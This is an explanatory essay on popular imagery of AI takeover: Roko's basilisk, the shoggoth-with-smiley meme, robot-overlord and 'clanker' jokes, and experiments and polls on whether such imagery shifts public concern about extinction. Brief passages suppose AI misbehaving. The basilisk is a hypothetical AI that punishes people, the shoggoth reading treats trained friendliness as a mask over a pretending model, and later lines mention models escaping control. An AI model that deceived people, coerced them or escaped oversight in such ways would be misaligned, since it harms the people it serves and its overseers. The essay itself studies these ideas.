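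Most LessWrong users rejected the argument. By the time the AI exists, people have either donated or not, so punishing them would only waste resources. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never carried it out, so people have good reason not to believe it. Nor does anyone know enough about how a future superintelligence would work to be in the copy's position.

Popular versions tend to leave out Roko's conclusion that people should never build a powerful AI that reasons in this way. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* turns the argument into a dilemma in which people who help to create the AI make humanity obsolete, and people who don't may suffer for eternity.

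Yudkowsky made Roko's basilisk famous by trying to suppress it. Within about four hours he had called Roko an idiot and banned the subject, and the ban lasted for years. Outsiders concluded that LessWrong's users must believe in the basilisk, and an anonymous editor said so on RationalWiki, which had an article about LessWrong. In 2014 the magazine Slate called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

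It is unclear how many people Roko's basilisk terrified. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* says the idea that it holds sway over a community is part of a "mythology" that grew because users could not discuss the subject on their own site. The Alignment Forum entry adds that outside accounts cite no evidence of widespread belief apart from the ban on discussing it. Both defences come from LessWrong's own circle, which has a reputation to protect.

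There is some evidence that the idea distressed a few people, but it doesn't show that the community as a whole was frightened. Roko mentioned one person at Yudkowsky's institute who had "terrible nightmares" about such a punishment, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that the post had done psychological damage to at least some readers. In 2014 he wrote that nobody had "actually been bitten by it", although a threat that doesn't work can still frighten people.

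The anthropologist Beth Singler was more interested in the argument's resemblance to religion than in its validity. In *Don't read this post*, Singler (2016) compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet because a mistaken unbeliever risks hell. A later article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, presents the idea of a superintelligence with its own intentions as an example of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns of thought in a setting regarded as secular. LessWrong suits this analysis because its members contrast their rationality with religion.

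The likeness is clear in the popular version, where an all-powerful being punishes those who fail to serve it. It is weaker in the original, because Pascal wanted readers to believe in God, whereas Roko wanted them not to build such an AI. Singler's reading is also an interpretation of a text and a community's arguments, so it doesn't show that people who worry about the basilisk do so for religious reasons.

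Religious imagery also appears in more cheerful pictures of AI. Stock images that recreate *The Creation of Adam* with a robot usually put the robot in Adam's place and the human in God's. Businesses with no religious purpose use these images on their websites, and a viewer can recognise the moment of creation without seeing any threat.

### The shoggoth with a smiling mask

The paperclip maximiser and the basilisk are older than chatbots. On 30 December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a rough black-and-white drawing of two identical monsters covered in eyes. One was labelled "GPT-3", after OpenAI's language model, and the other, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", had a small smiley face attached. According to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, the post got only about 600 likes in its first two months.

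The monsters are shoggoths, from H. P. Lovecraft's story *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), where they are shapeless slaves that can grow whatever organs a task requires. According to hedonicescalator's *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, Tetraspace simply wanted a recognisable picture of something inhuman and incomprehensible.

Goujon and Ricci's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* traces the meme through 1,271 posts and 630 images on X. The comparison with AI goes back to 2015, when a Reddit user saw a shoggoth in a Google program's image of a slug-like animal with too many eyes. People at that stage were comparing the monster to the pictures an AI produced, whereas Tetraspace later compared it to the AI itself.

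A more elaborate drawing, which the user anthrupad posted in February 2023, works as a diagram of how companies train a chatbot. Arrows connect three parts of the creature to three stages of training:

| Part of the picture | What it stands for | What a researcher would probably accept | What a researcher might dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The huge body with its eyes and tentacles | Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of it | Most of the model's abilities come from this stage, and it can write in many voices, including nasty ones | That one creature with its own wishes is behind all the voices |
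| The small pink human face | Fine-tuning on a smaller set of selected examples | A fairly small amount of data can change how the model responds | That the rest of the model stays as it was |
| The yellow smiley | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers steer the model | People can only rate what they see, so a model can earn a high rating for an answer that merely looks good | That the friendliness is a mask, separate from the model |

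The mask is the most debatable part. In RLHF, people compare answers, a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that this program scores highly. That training changes the same numbers inside the model that pretraining set, rather than adding a separate polite program to an unchanged model. Experiments are needed to find out how deep the changes go, and the answer may differ from one model to another.

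*Meme in AI*, a post to a mailing list about language, explains that the mask lets the creature pretend to care about humans. This goes further than the training diagram, because pretending requires a motive. The RLHF Book, a textbook on the technique, says that no single character in a model's output is its identity. If so, the vicious character that users can often trick a chatbot into producing is no more the real one behind the mask than the polite character is.

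The monster doesn't have to be read as menacing. Tetraspace was replying to a user who thought that people couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3 and had changed it to make it understandable. That user also described GPT-3 as a mirror, which would mean the body looks monstrous because it reflects everything people have written. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose article helped to spread the meme, compared the model to people, who also learn to predict the world around them and then have manners trained into them. Some shy and neurodivergent readers recognised the mask as the one they have to wear in social life.

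The picture also leaves out the end of Lovecraft's story, in which the beings who made the shoggoths caused the collapse of their own civilisation by creating them. Readers of Lovecraft can see an AI takeover in the drawing, but other people have to be told why a monster with a smiley face matters.

Goujon and Ricci report that Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used anthrupad's version of the shoggoth meme in a series of posts about training that got nearly 700,000 views. Elon Musk posted a shoggoth and later deleted it. Fans put the creature on mugs and clothes and made soft toys of it. Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023) excerpted a New York Times article that begins with an AI executive who had a shoggoth sticker on his laptop and called the shoggoth "the most important meme in A.I."

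By then people were using the drawing in several ways that Tetraspace hadn't planned. One version added a speech bubble in which the chatbot blames its creators for its behaviour. Another, the "Shoggoth girlfriend", replaced the subject of AI safety with a misogynist joke about women who hide a manipulative nature behind a pleasant face.

### Overlords, good manners and "clanker"

In the joke about welcoming "our new robot overlords", the speaker surrenders at once, without any argument about how machines might win. Much of the humour comes from the speaker's cowardice, as it did when the newsreader in *The Simpsons* changed sides before any giant ants had arrived. People can therefore enjoy the joke even if they think a robot uprising is impossible, and may enjoy it more for that reason.

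Some people have made surrender a daily habit by thanking chatbots in case of an uprising. *Are you polite to your bots?*, a discussion on a Lenovo forum, offered the idea as a fun topic for a Friday. In April 2025 an X user wondered how much OpenAI had spent on electricity because people say "please" and "thank you" to its models. Sam Altman answered "tens of millions of dollars well spent", and added "you never know", a short version of the uprising joke. He gave no calculation for the figure.

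Even the 12% in Future's survey who gave this reason may be fewer people than the coverage suggested. GovTech's *How many people are polite to AI* describes the 12% as a share of polite American users only, and 67% of American users were polite. Novyny.LIVE's *Afraid of a machine uprising* gives the American sample as 510 people, about half of whom used AI, so the number of Americans behind the headline would be nearer 20 than 30:

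510 × 0.5 × 0.67 × 0.12 ≈ 20.

That is about 4% of the Americans in the survey. Among the polite users, 82% said they were polite because it was a nice thing to do. About two-thirds of the impolite users told Future that they wanted to be brief.

Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, a larger survey, reports that 39% of 2,000 Americans think our past behaviour towards AI, Alexa, Siri "and all things robot" will one day be "taken into account somehow". This isn't clear evidence of more fear, because the wording doesn't mention an uprising or a punishment. People could agree with it because they expect robots to judge them, or because they expect a company to keep records of rude customers. The 39% also includes people who aren't polite to AI, so it can't be a count of those who say "please" out of fear.

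People also have practical reasons for being polite to AI. The Miami Herald's *Why majority of office workers say 'please' to AI* describes a poll of 2,000 American office workers who use AI, conducted by Talker Research for the training company TripleTen. In the poll, 86% said "please" and "thank you" to AI, and 27% did so every time. One respondent thought polite requests got better answers. Another didn't want to get into the habit of being rude, in case it carried over to people.

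*Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, in Scientific American, reports an informal online poll by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Nearly half of respondents said they were often polite to the chatbot, and about 16% said they "just give orders". The share who were polite is lower than the 86% in the office poll, but the two aren't directly comparable, because everyone in the office poll used AI and Mollick's respondents had chosen to answer. None of these figures is evidence that fear of robots is a common reason for politeness.

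"Clanker" is an insult from *Star Wars*, where it refers to droids. Michigan Public (2025) dates it to 2005. It spread on TikTok and Instagram in the summer of 2025. In one popular video from July, a man and a woman drive past a small delivery robot stuck on the grass and shout "Clanker!" at it. Gizmodo reports that people then started using the word for automated call centres and chatbots such as ChatGPT.

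Most of the complaints behind the word "clanker" are about machines that people already have to deal with. The Autismit wiki quotes Senator Ruben Gallego, who promised in June 2025 that his bill to let customer service callers reach a human would mean "you don't have to talk to a clanker if you don't want to". Mütt (2026), in *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives*, found that 13 of 20 news articles about "clanker" and similar words mentioned job losses and economic displacement. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) connects the word with a wider conflict over generative AI, in which some artists have built tools to stop companies from training models on their work.

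Insults such as "clanker" also reflect how people picture robots. The linguist Nicole Holliday, quoted by Fritinancy in *Word of the week*, thinks people tolerate such words because they see humans as the weaker side, and insulting the powerful is more acceptable than insulting the weak. The insult is then a mild version of the overlords joke, with defiance instead of surrender. The linguist Adam Aleksic points out that using an insult that sounds like a slur, awkwardly, means treating the robot as a being that someone can degrade. Mütt suggests that "clanker" can also have the opposite effect, undercutting grand claims about AI by describing it as ridiculous machinery.

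Some of the humour comes from racism. Mütt also analysed 118 Reddit discussions and found people using robot insults as substitutes for racist ones, though many users objected. Someone who enjoys saying "clanker" for that reason may have no opinion about AI.

### What does the joking do?

Writers on this kind of humour offer three accounts of its effects. If jokes relieve anxiety, worried people should feel calmer after making or hearing one. If they signal membership of a group, people should use them most where insiders will understand and outsiders won't. If they make a takeover seem unserious, people who see them should take a warning less seriously afterwards.

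The explanation that these memes signal group membership has the most evidence behind it. Goujon and Ricci call the early shoggoth a shibboleth, after the biblical word whose pronunciation revealed a person's tribe. Understanding it required recognising a monster from Lovecraft and knowing what RLHF was. Shoggoth stickers and mugs are a good way for people who work on machine learning to recognise each other, though they make little sense as explanations of the technology.

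The timing gives the account slight further support. Posts about the shoggoth increased sharply from February 2023 and then gradually declined, with a brief interruption when the New York Times wrote about the meme. People might have stopped using the meme as a badge once everyone understood it. But most memes fade anyway, and this decline began before the article appeared.

Programmers' jokes show the same kind of boundary. For *On Jokes and Boundaries*, Dorofeeva and Lammar (2025) collected 401 memes about AI and machine learning from a programmers' humour site and studied 60 of them closely. Many mock "vibe coders", who describe what they want to an AI and let it write the program. The study builds on research by Limor Shifman and her co-authors on how memes create solidarity and mark other people as outsiders. The programmers were worried about losing work or status to AI, so the findings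 are better evidence about AI humour in general than about takeover jokes.

Dorofeeva and Lammar also cite research on humour as relief from social tensions that people can't resolve. That would fit jokes about a takeover, which most people can do little to prevent. In *Playing Dead*, Vickery (2025) similarly interprets 280 TikTok videos in which young Americans joke about school shootings as a mixture of coping, criticism and parody.

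But a study of videos or memes can't measure whether the people who made them felt better. American pupils also have drills for school shootings, while many people who joke about robot overlords don't seem to have been anxious about them. Denise, the invented bus driver who types "Skynet" under every robot video, rated her worry at 1 out of 10, so she had little anxiety for a joke to relieve. To test the account, researchers would have to measure people's anxiety before and after they saw the jokes, and compare the change with that in people who saw jokes about something else.

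The idea that humour makes AI takeover seem unserious draws on *Memes About AI as Sociotechnical Narratives*, a study of 560 memes posted on the website Imgflip between 2016 and 2025. AI takeover was one of the four categories the researchers read most closely. They found that most of the memes repeated the dominant images of AI and did little to challenge them, and that humour tended to play down disagreement. They call this "dormant agonism", meaning that the conflict remains but nobody pursues it.

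This plausibly describes the comments under a robot video. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone and someone who finds the idea absurd can both get a laugh by posting the overlords joke, without discovering that they disagree. But the researchers coded what the pictures and captions contained, which doesn't show how the memes affect readers. A flat joke may not change a reader's opinion. It may even help spread a warning, since readers who had met the paperclip maximiser as a joke would at least have heard that a machine doesn't need to hate people to be dangerous.

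## Whether rogue AI imagery changes attitudes

Experiments can show whether a picture of Skynet makes people more worried about AI, which meme counts can't, but researchers have run only a few. In one, with nearly 2,000 people, stills of film villains had no detectable effect on their own. In another, with 170 people, a short article about AI agents talking to each other made readers see AI as more of an existential threat. The two experiments also differed in what the control group saw and what the researchers asked, so they don't establish that real systems frighten people and films don't.

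### Pictures of Skynet and Ultron

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within a nationally representative online survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI that mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves", then saw a randomly chosen combination of text and pictures.

One text said that AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. The other said that it brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". People read one text, both or neither. They also saw either no pictures or one of three sets. The first set showed an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, the second showed two friendly-looking personal robots, and the third showed film villains: a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the murderous AI of a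 2015 *Avengers* film. This made 16 combinations of text and pictures, with about 120 people in each.

Respondents then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the answers on the ban and averaged the three into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful text, 2.55 after both texts, 2.50 after no text and 2.41 after the warning. Only the gap between the hopeful text and the warning was statistically significant, at a little under a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average). Neither the hopeful text nor the warning that AI might end humanity had a clear effect compared with no text.

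The pictures had no significant effect on average, but their effect depended on the accompanying text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the speaker and Siri with the hopeful text, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the warning. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not know what a picture of Ultron implies for AI policy until they read a text that interprets it.

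The half-point gap between those two groups probably exaggerates the effect of the right pairing of text and picture. With 16 groups of this size, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 0.3 points even if neither the texts nor the pictures had any effect. The overall combined effect was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01), but Bingaman and colleagues had posed it as an open question, not a prediction. In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on how science fiction influences people, Pintér (2026) concludes from this experiment that films might fundamentally influence public acceptance of AI. That conclusion is too strong, because the film pictures had no detectable effect by themselves.

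Support for AI is also a poor measure of worry about a takeover. Someone who fears a takeover might favour public funding for AI research because they hope it will make AI safer, and would then score as more supportive of AI.

### The words "killer robots"

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether campaigners against autonomous weapons were frightening the public with language from films. According to Pintér, the polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for the study in 2013. Young and Carpenter published the results in 2018 and summarised them for Good Authority, a political science website.

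Young and Carpenter varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They also asked people which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions before the weapons questions and half afterwards, so only the first half had just been thinking about such films when they reached the weapons questions.

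Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey had given the same result for the name. Support for a campaign to ban the weapons also didn't change when the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling public concern rather than manufacturing it.

Devoted science fiction viewers were the exception. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and the most devoted opposed them even more strongly if they had answered the film questions first. Pintér recounts that viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* were also more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

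The effect of the reminder on fans is better evidence than the link between viewing and opposition, because the survey randomly varied who got the film questions first. Devoted viewers may have been suspicious of armed machines before they saw the films, which could explain the link. But the reminder result depends on few people. If 100 of the 1,000 respondents were devoted fans, it would compare about 50 fans with another 50.

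Alternatively, the name may have made no difference because a question about weapons that can kill without a human decision reminds people of *The Terminator* whatever the weapons are called. Respondents who never saw the words "killer robots" may have pictured one anyway. Young and Carpenter have some evidence against this. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. That evidence is limited, since most of the Budapest students who denied that science fiction had influenced them had brought it up themselves.

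People do change their attitudes to autonomous weapons when they get a reason to. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz replied to Carpenter that support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. Learning that a weapon might be needed helps people judge whether an army should have it, whereas a frightening name for the same weapon adds very little information.

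### An article about AI-only social media

Shortly after Moltbook became public, researchers recruited 170 people in the United States for an online experiment. They randomly gave each person either a brief article about AI-only social media or one about human-centred uses of AI. Few participants knew much about AI-only platforms beforehand.

People who had read about AI-only social media rated AI as more of an existential threat, according to *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception*. Heavy users of AI tools accounted for most of the difference, and general anxiety about AI followed a similar pattern. The researchers extended a theory that people treat computers as social beings. They argue that public anxiety can depend on how AI systems interact in groups as well as on how capable each system is.

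The comparison article makes the result harder to interpret, because reading about human-centred AI could have reassured people. Some of the difference between the groups would then come from reassurance rather than alarm. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, the average for people who read no text was exactly halfway between the averages for those who read the hopeful text and those who read the warning. If the same thing happened here, the article about AI-only social media caused only half of the difference. A third group that read nothing about AI would have shown how much each article contributed.

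### How small an effect could the experiments detect?

An experiment with too few people can easily miss a real effect. Its statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, an experiment has 80% power if the true difference between them is about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations.

The square root is the standard error, which is how much the difference between the two averages typically varies by chance. Researchers normally call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For four experiments in five to reach that threshold, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above it, which is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero.

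With 170 people in two equal groups, the sum is 2.8 × √(2/85), or about 0.43. The larger experiments could detect much smaller effects:

| Experiment | Comparison | People in each group | Difference needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | Film villains or no picture | 548 and 461 | 0.18 SD |
| Bingaman and colleagues | Warning or no text | 490 and 469 | 0.18 SD |
| Bingaman and colleagues | One combination of text and pictures or another | About 120 and 120 | 0.36 SD |
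| Young and Carpenter | Film questions first or last | About 500 and 500 | 0.18 SD |
| AI-only social media | AI-only social media or human-centred AI | About 85 and 85 | 0.43 SD |

On Bingaman and colleagues' scale, 0.18 standard deviations is about 0.17 points. Average support would change by that much if one person in six moved one step on all three questions, for instance from "neither support nor oppose" to "somewhat support". If opinion on a yes-or-no question were evenly divided, as it might be in a survey like Young and Carpenter's, a change of 0.18 standard deviations would raise the share answering yes from 50% to about 59%.

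A null result from an experiment of this size can therefore rule out a large effect but not a small one. If the film villains had lowered average support by 0.3 points, Bingaman and colleagues would almost certainly have detected it, but they would usually have missed a drop of 0.05 points.

In the averages that Bingaman and colleagues report, support for AI was 0.09 points lower among people who read the warning about the end of humanity than among people who read no text. The margin of error is about 0.12 points either way, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.21 points to a rise of 0.03. A single sentence of warning probably doesn't reduce support by more than about a fifth of a point, at least for the few minutes the survey lasted, but the result doesn't rule out a smaller fall.

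Small effects could still be important if people see such pictures every week and the effects add up. But the effects could also wear off before people see the next picture. These experiments can't distinguish between the two, because each measured attitudes only once, right after a single exposure.

Small experiments can also overstate the effects they find. With 85 people in each group, a difference has to reach 0.30 standard deviations to count as significant. Suppose the article about AI-only social media raised perceived threat by 0.2 standard deviations. An experiment of this size would detect that effect only about one time in four, and when it did, it would overstate the effect by at least half. The published result is therefore better evidence that the article raised perceived threat than of how much it did.

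The finding about heavy AI users is weaker still. If half the participants were heavy users, only 42 or 43 heavy users and as many light users read each article. The article's effects on the two groups would have to differ by about 0.86 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would be a large difference for one short article to produce. Heavy users may well have reacted more strongly, but being confident of that would require a much larger sample.

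### Before and after a Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the lecture.

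People answered anonymously on their phones. For the main question, they chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, for how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys.

The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but a few people changing their answers can move the median by 20 points because it can only jump from one range's midpoint to the next.

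People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern makes sense if the arguments were new to some of the audience and familiar to the rest. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone who learned a lot from the talk might have decided they had known less than they thought, and that alone would make newcomers look more persuadable. The fall among experts comes from two people.

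Heavy AI users reacted most to the article about AI-only social media, while at Harvard the most knowledgeable people reacted least. The two results are compatible because how often people use tools like ChatGPT can have little to do with how well they know the arguments about extinction.

The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour in a room with people who take them seriously. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some audience members may have felt pressure to report a higher estimate. Forty people answered before the event but not afterwards, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who answered beforehand would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The two men who led the conversation also wrote up the results, and Soares has a book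 to promote.

The audience was far from typical even before Soares spoke, with 93% agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their median estimate at that point was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5%. People who choose to attend a talk on why AI may kill everyone are probably more open to the idea than people who don't.

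Pintér describes a study in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about humans and robots. Afterward, nearly half considered a technological takeover realistic. Nobody had asked them this before the films, so it is unclear whether the films raised that figure, lowered it or made no difference.

### Is a real system more frightening than a film?

Most people learn nothing new from a film still. They already know that Skynet is evil and fictional, so it would be reasonable for a picture of it not to change their opinion of AI. An article about AI agents that talk to each other describes something real that many readers may not have known about. If this explanation is right, people react more to the article because they learn more from it.

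The experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly. Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI in general, Young and Carpenter measured attitudes to weapons, and only the experiment on AI-only social media measured perceived existential threat. Skynet might also have raised perceived threat in 2020, but the experiment didn't measure it. Reading an article also takes longer than looking at a picture, and AI changed a great deal between the three sets of data, which come from 2013, 2020 and 2026.

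A direct test would show people a film still, a report of a real system, both or neither, and then measure the same attitudes in all four groups. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. The group that saw both would help test whether pictures work mainly by reinforcing a text. If they do, a Terminator at the top of an article about the Hugging Face breach might make the article more alarming, even though the picture alone would have no effect.

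There is better evidence that one post about a real system can change opinions, though it concerns AI art, not takeover. For *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans in December 2022, soon after AI image generators became popular. Each respondent saw either one of four real tweets or no tweet, with about 200 people in each group. In one tweet, an artist posted four AI-generated images and wrote, "As an artist I am extremely concerned." People who saw it scored 0.28 points lower on a five-point scale of support for AI art than people who saw no tweet. A tweet praising AI art as real art raised support by 0.23 points.

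Because the tweets were real, they differed in several ways at once, so Brewer and colleagues couldn't tell whether people had responded to the words, the pictures or the person posting. A *New York Times* tweet that presented both sides of the argument had no significant effect.

Meeting a real system can also calm people down. Pintér summarises a study of a city robot called IURO, in which people arrived with hopes and fears from films and adjusted them to what they saw when they met the robot. How much a report about a real system frightens people must depend on its content and accuracy. Given what Li found about Moltbook, readers who thought the machines came up with its most alarming posts themselves might be reacting to a partly fictional threat, even though the website is real.

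### What years of science fiction might do

Cultivation theory is about the effect of years of exposure, which none of these experiments could measure. The communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues, who developed the theory in the 1970s, argued that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to think the real world resembles the one on the screen. Later researchers applied the theory to particular genres, because people who mostly watch crime dramas see a different world on screen than people who mostly watch science fiction.

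If science fiction mostly portrays AI as a menace, the theory predicts that its regular viewers will see AI as more of a menace than other people do. But nobody seems to have established that science fiction mostly portrays AI this way. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) note that earlier accounts suggested frightening portrayals outweigh friendly ones but did not analyse the portrayals systematically. Someone who has watched every episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* has seen far more of Data, a helpful android, than most people have seen of the Terminator.

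Some evidence supports the prediction. Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed a representative sample of 1,541 Americans in 2015. Pintér reports that respondents who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The link was moderate and remained after Liang and Lee controlled for demographic differences. About 26% of the whole sample reported moderate or high fear.

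In the survey with the Skynet pictures, people who frequently watched science fiction were more likely to support AI, but the link was not significant once Brewer and colleagues allowed for gender, education, interest in technology news and other differences. The University of Delaware, where most of the researchers worked, reported that 67% of frequent viewers thought society should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch science fiction. Many of the frequent viewers may have been interested in technology, which would lead them both to watch science fiction and to support AI.

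The researchers also interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later, so they could see whether heavy viewers had changed their minds more than others, which a single survey can't show. Science fiction viewing didn't predict any change in support. But six months is short for a process that supposedly takes years, and most adults had seen films like *The Terminator* long before the study began.

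The link between watching science fiction and support seemed to depend on whether people also followed technology news or talked about technology. Among those who regularly followed technology news, predicted support at the second interview was 2.89 for regular science fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. But among science fiction fans, predicted support was 2.65 for people who never talked about technology and 1.77 for those who often did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI in 2020, led fans to see the frightening films as exaggerated, while in conversation people kept returning to those films because they were more fun to talk about.

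Both explanations are guesses, and the figures are predictions for people at the extremes, where there were few respondents. Adding the combinations to the analysis explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's answers. News coverage has also changed since 2020, becoming darker after ChatGPT's release. If news coverage does shape how fans interpret their films, it could now be having the opposite effect.

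Before any of this, the researchers had asked all 1,936 people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% named science fiction, including 35 people who named *The Terminator* or Skynet. The imagination gap may make Skynet an easy answer to give, but those who named science fiction were no more opposed to AI than anyone else. People who mentioned a danger, such as job loss, surveillance or a takeover, were more opposed.

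Whether people find films realistic may affect their views of AI more than how many they watch. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. Those who thought films, television and games depicted AI realistically were more likely to see AI as a potential "apocalyptic robot" or emotional partner than to imagine it taking jobs or spying on people. The influence could run either way, since people who already expect a robot uprising would find films like *The Terminator* more realistic.

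These studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Liang and Lee asked about fear, the Delaware researchers asked about support, and a person can be high in both. The 2022 survey on AI art measured hopes and worries separately. Compared with people who seldom or never watched science fiction, frequent viewers scored about 0.4 points higher on support for AI art and about 0.2 points higher on the belief that image generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. Across the whole sample, support for AI art was almost unrelated to the belief that it would hurt artists.

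Frequent viewers also had stronger opinions on both subjects, perhaps because they had thought about AI more than other people. In a supplementary analysis, Brewer and colleagues tested whether technology news, science fiction or political views altered the effects of the tweets, and only science fiction did. The worried artist's tweet reduced support for AI art more among people who watched more science fiction, much as Young and Carpenter's film questions had affected only devoted fans.

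## How concern and dismissal coexist in public opinion

Unlike experiments with pictures and articles, which measure how people react to something new, opinion polls measure what people already think. Most Americans don't hold a firm view about human extinction from AI. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults, between 31 March and 2 April, how concerned they were about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". In that poll, 18% were very concerned and 16% were not concerned at all. The rest were somewhat concerned (27%), not very concerned (22%) or not sure (18%).

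People who say they know a lot about AI are not necessarily more dismissive of its risks. In a YouGov poll from late 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of all respondents were concerned about extinction, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. People often overrate their own knowledge, so this is weak evidence that learning about AI makes anyone more worried.

### Has fear of extinction grown?

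YouGov put its extinction question to 20,810 adults in 2023 and has repeated it several times since. Pew Research Center (2026) has run a longer series on a milder question, asking whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Year | Very or somewhat concerned about extinction | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
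|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% |
| 2022 | – | 38% |
| 2023 | 46%, then 43% | 52% |
| 2024 | 36% | 51% |
| 2025 | 37%, then 43% | 50% |
| 2026 | 45% | 52% |

General concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and has hardly moved since. Concern about extinction fell by ten points between the first 2023 poll and late 2024, while general concern fell by one, so the two questions don't seem to measure the same worry. Most of the recovery in concern about extinction came between March and June 2025, according to YouGov (2025).

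The recent extinction polls each have a margin of error of about four points, so two of them need to differ by five or six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The rise from 36% to 45% is large enough, but the difference between 46% in 2023 and 45% in 2026 is not. The share of Americans worried about extinction was therefore about the same after three years of public warnings.

Outright dismissal has become less common, though. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 23% of adults were not at all concerned and 11% were unsure. By spring 2026 those figures were 16% and 18%. The two polls covered different people, so they can't show whether some of the dismissers became unsure. The 2026 respondents had also just answered many other questions about AI, on subjects such as deepfakes, weapons and conscious machines, which may have affected their answers.

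All these polls came before the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a later survey of 2,140 American adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Without answers to the same questions from before the summer, we can't tell how much the breach and the resignation contributed to these views.

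The phrase "human control" is also broad. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press article on the survey, connects it with powerful models escaping control, a risk it calls "once the stuff of science fiction". But a respondent could also have been thinking of a person checking an algorithm's decision about a loan. In YouGov's spring poll, 80% were concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, far more than were concerned about extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

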